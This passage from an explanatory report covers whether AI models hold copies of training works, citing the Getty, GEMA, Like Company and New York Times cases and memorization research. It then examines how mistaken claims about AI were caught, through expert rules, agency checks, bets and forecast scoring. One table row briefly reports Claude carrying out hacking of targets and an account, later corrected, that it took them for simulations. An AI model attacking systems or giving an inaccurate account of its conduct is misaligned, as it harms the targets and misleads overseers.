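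The IPKat guest post cites the English ruling against the German one, and argues that a model stores statistical relationships rather than works. The ruling is weak support for that, because Getty had not claimed otherwise. Anyone making this argument also has to explain why relationships that reproduce a whole lyric on request do not contain the lyric. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* makes the more useful criticism that lawyers treat training as a single act. Collecting and preparing texts clearly leaves ordinary copies on disks. The training loop mostly makes brief technical copies in memory, and the finished weights need separate analysis.

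### How easily a work must come out

Cooper co-wrote two papers that differ on when a model is a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under American copyright law, even if a filter stops every user from seeing the work. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract.

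Both views can be right, since one interprets the statute and the other predicts how judges will rule. Lemley and Cooper call the result they expect "unsatisfying as a policy matter" and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented Meta, Stability AI and, in *Bartz*, Anthropic, although he had no clients as of July 2026. The table applies each view to four works for which there is evidence.

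| Work and model | Evidence | If memorized means copied | If extraction must be straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | Nearly the whole book from its first words | Copy | Copy |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | Under 0.4% extractable | Probably no copy | No copy |
| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5% memorized; 12.3% extractable word for word with 100,000 tries per passage | Copy | Probably no copy |
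| A song that Suno's model returns once in 176 tries | A recognizable melody | Copy, if the match is close enough | Unclear |

In the Suno judgment, the Munich court said that reproduction does not require anyone to be able to call up the work reliably. But GEMA lost its claim under a separate right, making a work available to the public, because a user might need up to 176 attempts. At a rate of one in 176, a user would need about 526 tries for a 95% chance of getting the song.

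A functional test is appealing because a copy that nobody can extract does an author little harm. But its result can change while the weights stay the same. Extraction from ChatGPT looked difficult until researchers found the right prompt in 2023, and it would be odd if their discovery had turned the model into a copy. The stricter reading avoids this problem. It also makes many models copies of some works, though that does not make them illegal. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on how the lawsuits should end, and under Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, a copy inside a model may still be fair use.

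European scholars are having a similar argument. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction. That objection is difficult to win with because the EU directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part".

### The cases still open

Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The High Court judge had given permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal won't settle every UK question about AI and copyright (Pinsent Masons, 2026). It concerns whether an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad could infringe in the UK without having memorized anything, and extraction research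 would hardly matter to such a claim. If Getty loses, the next claimant will have to show that its works are in the weights.

Neither Munich judgment is final. OpenAI has appealed, and its case was pending before the Munich Court of Appeals in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Suno can also appeal.

The Munich court declined to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance in the OpenAI case because it thought the law left no doubt, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But a Hungarian court referred four questions in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs news websites and says that Google's chatbot, Gemini, copied its articles. In its main example, a user asked for a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to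 Lake Balaton. Gemini's response included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned, a detail that is hard to present as copying.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He still answers them, warning that some of his views are provisional, and discusses the trained model in those answers. The case also concerns a special right of press publishers, not copyright in the articles. The judges can therefore decide it without saying whether a model is a copy, much as Verfassungsblog (2025) had predicted.

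Szpunar considers training on protected works generally lawful under the text and data mining exception unless the owner opts out, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. This view is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that the exception is unavailable if developers cannot prevent memorization. His opinion does not bind the Court, which was still deliberating after he delivered it.

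In the United States, *New York Times v. OpenAI* could yet produce a ruling on the model itself. The complaint compares GPT-4's output with a *Times* investigation of New York City's taxi trade. The model reproduced paragraph after paragraph with small changes, such as "yellow cabs" instead of "signature yellow cabs", and left out two sentences about the mayors. The *Times* had used prompts ranging from one sentence to several paragraphs of an article. OpenAI called this "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". In 2025 the court let the claims about infringing outputs go forward. But when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, no American court had yet addressed whether a model is a copy.

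The case may produce evidence on how often ordinary users receive copied text. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the trial judge upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a memorized *Times* passage, a random sample of that size would include about 200. If a reliable search found none, the true rate would very probably be below one in six million. Finding none would help OpenAI on damages and fair use, but the model could still contain articles that none of those users asked for.

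## How such errors could be caught earlier

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office wrote that a model's weights can contain copies of training text. Researchers had known for more than four years by then that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training data. Some mistaken claims about AI went uncorrected for much longer, and others for only a few months. The table lists the dates for the main ones.

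| Claim | Made | First good evidence against it | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending perceptrons to several layers is probably "sterile" (Minsky and Papert) | 1969 | 1985, backpropagation | Not in the 1988 reissue |
| Regenerating training data is overfitting (OpenAI to the Patent Office) | 2019 | 2018, planted secrets | OpenAI, in part, 2023 |
| Language models stitch together observed sequences (the parrots paper) | 2021 | 2020, GPT-3's arithmetic | Mitchell, in part, in a later blog post |
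| Their text does not rest on any model of the world (the same paper) | 2021 | 2022, Othello-GPT | Still in dispute |
| Abilities appear suddenly as models grow (Wei) | 2022 | 2023, the same answers with different scoring | Wei's paper had warned about scoring |
| A single neuron usually mixes unrelated concepts (Anthropic and others) | 2023 | January 2026, tracing with neurons | Cammarata, October 2026 |
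| Training on public data rules out privacy invasion (LeCun to the Senate) | September 2023 | 2020, GPT-2 | Not at the hearing |
| A model holds no copies (Google and OpenAI to the Copyright Office) | October 2023 | 2020, GPT-2 | OpenAI, in part, 2023; the Office, May 2025 |
| Recent advances have resolved the black box problem (Andreessen Horowitz) | November 2023 | October 2023, state of the research | Casado and Carmack, later, but apparently not to either government |
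| Autoregressive models cannot plan, even in principle (Kambhampati, LeCun) | Early 2024 | September 2024, o1-preview | Kambhampati's group, in part, the same month |
| Language models store no personal data (Hamburg) | July 2024 | 2020, GPT-2 | European Data Protection Board, December 2024 |
| Claude took its hacking targets for simulations (Anthropic) | July 2026 | September 2026, edited records | Anthropic, September 2026 |

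In six of the twelve rows, the evidence is older than the claim: OpenAI's remark about overfitting, the "stitching" description, LeCun's assurance about privacy, the denials of 2023, the black box letter and Hamburg's paper. More research would not have prevented these errors, because the people who made the claims either didn't know the existing research or didn't pass it on accurately. Google could have learned of it from its own researchers, some of whom had helped write the 2018 paper on planted secrets.

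The other six claims went beyond the evidence of their day, and nobody could have looked up the answer. To avoid such errors, researchers have to claim less or test sooner. The perceptron claim was also partly a failure to pass on research, because Minsky and Papert had called their judgment intuitive and many readers repeated it without saying so.

### Saying in advance what would refute a claim

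The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, challenges people who dismiss a model's successes as imitation to say what result would change their minds. The test must be one that someone could run, with a measurable outcome, and the same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. They must choose the test before the evidence is available and accept the result.

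Bender and Koller came close to this when they wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. The claim was specific enough that GPT-3's arithmetic refuted it before they presented their paper. The "stitching" claim in the parrots paper gave no length for the pieces being joined, so defenders can assume shorter pieces whenever a counterexample appears. If the paper had said that models only join runs of at least five words from their training text, anyone with access to the text could have checked.

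The Arizona group's planning tests had measurable outcomes but did not meet Gilestro's second condition, because people never took the renamed version that GPT-4 failed badly.

A researcher who states a test for a claim loses little except some freedom to reinterpret the claim later. Tests are harder to state for claims about understanding. Gilestro does not accept "genuine understanding" as a criterion unless someone can say how to test for it, and this requirement favors people who judge minds by what they do. But a critic who thinks understanding requires contact with the world could still say what kind of contact would be enough, and Gilestro accepts that kind of doubt as legitimate.

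### Fairer tests, repeated more often

Failure on a test may come from a problem with the test rather than a lack of ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet babies stare longer at a puppet show when an unsupported object floats, as if surprised. They seem to know that objects fall but lack the motor control to show it.

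Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that a failure reflects a missing capacity. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts could be the reason, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

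*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes a similar correction for language models. One study found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received no examples. When another researcher gave them a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

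The error about planning was to extend a sound result about GPT-4 to every model that writes one token at a time. Fairer tests would not have prevented this, because GPT-4 solved few of the renamed problems even with the Arizona group's help, much like Nim.

Researchers have made similar mistakes about vision. Some suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) concluded that these might not be necessary. A proof can also mislead if readers forget its premises. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* cites a theorem that models like GPT cannot solve many step-by-step reasoning problems if they have to answer at once. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps.

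Running the same test on each new model is the best remedy for outdated claims. In a 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati joked that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. This was roughly right about GPT-4 but would be bad advice about the best models of 2026. The Arizona researchers learned how fast models were improving at planning because they kept repeating their own test. Running all 600 problems at o1-preview's price would have cost only about $250.

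Repeating an old test helps only if others use the new results. LeCun's slide from January 2024 still relied on the group's results for GPT-3, although the group's better results for GPT-4 were already public. Researchers also get little credit for repeating old tests, so somebody would probably have to pay them to do it.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. This would have suited the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly. Wei and Schaeffer could have chosen the scoring rules together and then tested a new family of models. This can take months, and both sides have to want an answer. Such a collaboration would not have helped with the copyright comments, because the companies' opponents already had the evidence and the companies had no reason to emphasize it.

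### Expert evidence in court

Courts have occasionally caught misused research without any special procedure. In a case about GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, the plaintiffs cited the finding that larger models memorize more to argue that Copilot was increasingly likely to repeat their code. The judge was not persuaded, partly because the study didn't concern their code. Carlini, who led the study, agrees with the judge and adds that developers may find ways to make smaller models equally useful. He also points out that Getty cited his work on Stable Diffusion, which had found no Getty images. He advises lawyers to gather their own evidence about the model and the works in their case.

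Rule 702 is the main safeguard for expert testimony in US federal courts. Under the version amended in 2023 (Trial Magazine, 2025), the side that offers an expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the court, and that it rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods.

According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, wanted the rules committee to issue standards against overstatement. When he learned that official notes can only accompany a change to a rule, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma". Under the note to the eventual amendment, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective, according to JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended*. The committee received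 more than 500 comments on the proposed change, many of them hostile, as Open Casebook records.

Rule 702 would not have caught any of the twelve errors in the table. The errors reached the public and officials through papers, comments, letters and speeches, and no judge had to decide whether to admit them as expert testimony. In *Getty*, the claim that Stable Diffusion stores no copies decided the outcome, but Getty had not contested it. Rules about experts also do little when a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true, as in the early stages of *Andersen* and *Garcia*.

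The rule matters more in cases that get as far as expert evidence. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a copyright case about training a legal research tool, Bibas (2023) considered six motions to exclude experts. In a current case, authors suing the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML have an expert who used a language model to judge whether the defendants' model had memorized the authors' work. The defendants say he merely prompted ChatGPT and parroted its answers (Mealey's, *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026)). The authors reply that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him (Mealey's, *Authors* (2026)). The court has set a new date, December 18, for its hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

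A language model may be a reliable judge, but the expert should show how often it is wrong. He could test it on books that the defendants' model cannot have seen. If it flagged memorization in 10 of 100 such books, flagging it in 12 of 100 books from the training data would be little evidence of memorization. The expert's opinion also covers the authors' styles, and a model can learn a style without memorizing any passage.

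### Neutral experts and access to models

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. Judge Alsup wrote an opinion on the practice in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2011), fourteen years before he decided *Bartz*. But according to *Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706*, federal judges are generally reluctant to appoint their own experts and have done so mostly in antitrust, patent, mass injury and other technical cases. Finnegan's *Experts in Patent Cases* mentions one such case, about mapping DNA sequences, in which the judge thought the questions were far outside what courts usually decide.

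A neutral expert could have run the missing control test in the Munich case against Suno, but the court declined to appoint one. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, an expert could draw a random sample of outputs and sort them into categories. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. An expert would not have helped in *Getty*, because a judge has little reason to investigate a fact that neither side disputes.

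Judges can also appoint a special master to handle part of a case. Cindy L. Chang, writing in a New York University law journal, proposes using special masters for technical questions in AI class actions, for example during the exchange of electronic evidence. In December 2024, a New York judge appointed one to deal with electronic records in a music industry suit about AI, as Mealey's reported in *Special Master Appointed In Music Industry AI Copyright Suit* (2024).

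An expert also needs access to the model, because a company's public product may not reveal the token probabilities that make memorization easy to measure. Companies are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, but they may least trust the people best able to test their models. In *Andersen*, the defendants objected to giving the artists' expert Ben Zhao access to protected material, saying he focused on tools that "sabotage" their models. They named his former student Emily Wenger as an example of a qualified alternative. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros asks parties in Andersen v. Stability* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge then asked both sides whether Wenger could serve.

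American civil procedure already requires parties to correct disclosures and expert reports that turn out to be wrong. This requirement works best when someone can check the disclosures and reports. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a case in which Meta had listed only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, as training material. The plaintiffs pointed this out, and the judge said such a small number "seems rather fanciful to me".

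Lawyers can also correct an error quickly once somebody exposes it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about a Minnesota law against political deepfakes, the state submitted a declaration by the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock. He had drafted it with help from a language model, and it cited two articles that do not exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), the state's lawyers promptly apologized. The court appreciated the apology but reminded them that they were personally responsible for the accuracy of everything they filed.

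Companies that comment on an agency's policy questions have no comparable routine duty to update their comments. An agency could ask them to correct any technical statement they later learn is wrong, at least until it publishes its report. In the Copyright Office's inquiry, such a duty would have covered a year and a half of new extraction research.

### What agencies could ask for

The Copyright Office let people reply to one another's comments, which was an easy and effective check. The replies brought out both the extraction research and OpenAI's admission that models can memorize training data. Andreessen Horowitz's letter to President Biden did not go through a similar exchange. A single question about which advancements had resolved the black box problem would probably have exposed the error.

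Agencies could also pay for independent tests. For about $21,000, the Copyright Office could have had researchers test Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 random books. Hamburg's commissioner could have asked a laboratory to try to extract the addresses of volunteers whose details are on the web. A failed attempt would have proved little, but even one success would have refuted the claim that nobody can recover personal data.

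Since December 2024, the European Data Protection Board has expected developers to test their own models and national authorities to review the evidence. This is less work for the authorities, but the developer chooses which attacks to try unless an authority asks for more.

Disclosing interests takes little effort and is already common in research. Lemley and Cooper list Lemley's former clients in their article's opening note. Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insect cognition, declares that professional stake before citing evidence about the intelligence of bees. But disclosure would have caught few of the errors in the table, because everyone already knew that Google wanted to train on copyrighted books and that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI. It would be more useful for an agency to ask whether a company's own researchers have published anything that bears on its claim, which would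 have required Google to mention the planted secrets.

Review dates would help catch claims that were true of older models but not of newer ones. When an agency publishes an official document on what language models can or cannot do, it should name the models it means and say when it will review the claims. A claim about planning based on GPT-4 would then have come up for review after o1-preview appeared. Reviews take staff time, and companies need rules that don't change every few months, but an agency could review the technical claims once a year without changing its rules as often.

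### A bet on image models

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. A commenter called Vitor argued on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, that such failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model". Alexander expected slightly better models to fix them. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on the same blog, describes the bet they made. They chose five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 1, 2025, the best available model had drawn at least one completely correct image for three of the five prompts. They named the writer Gwern as judge in case they disagreed.

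Alexander declared victory after three months. Readers objected, and graders at the data-labeling company Surge AI accepted only one of the five prompts, then two in January 2024. In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The terms of the bet had therefore allowed people to catch the optimist's premature claim almost three years before the pessimist turned out to be wrong.

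Other forecasters were also too optimistic. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community gave a 90% chance that Surge AI's founder would accept a win in 2023, but he did not. Forecasters had to predict how strict he would be as well as how good the models would get.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered putting parts together. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. In less than an hour, Marcus found half a dozen other requests that GPT-4o got wrong, including one for a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. He had made a similar objection in 2022 in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, where he pointed to a 1,600-item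 test as a better measure.

Marcus is right that the bet set a low bar. If a model draws each scene correctly only one time in five, its chance of producing at least one correct image in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. It would then meet the bar on three or more of the five prompts about 99% of the time. The bet was therefore a good test of whether models could ever draw such scenes, but a poor test of their reliability. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did better than the bet required, getting all five right on the first try.

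Marcus then predicted that simple failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This prediction has a date but no measure of "easy". According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, another of his bets involves achievements such as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. People could disagree about whether the mathematical proofs of 2026 count, especially since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

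A bet like Alexander's would have suited the claim about planning. If LeCun had bet in January 2024 that no language model would solve 90% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems by the end of the year, he would have lost in September. Bets don't help with a claim that published evidence already contradicts, and people who make confident claims can refuse to bet.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

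A forecaster may win a single bet by luck, so it is better to score many forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
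| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, by the time people need, that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of a survey of AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

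Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by December 2027, and he attributes his own errors partly to expecting a return to the slower progress of earlier years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

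The five rows are not independent evidence, because models that improve faster than expected are likely to do better in both mathematics and programming and to bring in more money. Forecasters also don't always underestimate progress. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak signs that forecasters overestimated it.

Scoring forecasts takes little work once people have written them down with numbers and dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of the 2025 AI Digest survey, which already has a 2026 edition. Scoring would not have caught the denials about memorization, but a record like Todd's should make people more careful about saying AI will never do something.

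### Uncertainty, hindsight and confident claims that were right

Judges and regulators have to decide before the science is settled, and a judge who waits still favors one side by leaving things as they are. But most of these remedies don't require waiting for certainty. Rule 702 sets only a more-likely-than-not standard, and a reply to a comment takes weeks. A court can also limit its finding to the works in front of it, as Judge Chhabria did in *Kadrey*.

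Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the table contains only claims that later evidence counted against and so cannot show how often confident claims fail. Suppose officials receive 1,000 technical claims and 20 are false. A check that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would flag 16 false claims and 49 true ones, so about three quarters of its warnings would be mistaken. Investigating every confident claim in depth would therefore waste a lot of effort, while asking for a source would take little even when the claim is true.

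A public scorecard can have the same problem if whoever runs it chooses which forecasts to include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five settled by August 2026 had come true. The failures include forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This seems to be only weak evidence against Todd, because loud predictions are often extreme and five is a tiny sample. One success in five would be unsurprising if the true success rate was 5% or if it was 60%. Avoiding this selection problem would require choosing a set of claims before knowing the outcomes and reporting on all of them.

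Many confident claims proved right. The theorems in *Perceptrons* still hold. Alexander was right that better models would draw the scenes, though wrong about how soon. The Ledger's one success was a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind's model did in 2025. In March 2025, Todd argued that the four main sources of AI progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on total employment or economic output.

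Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which claims need checking. Schmidt's forecast sounded much bolder than Google's comment to the Copyright Office, but the forecast was right. Nobody could have verified it in July 2025, whereas anyone at the Office could have checked Google's comment against published papers the day it arrived.
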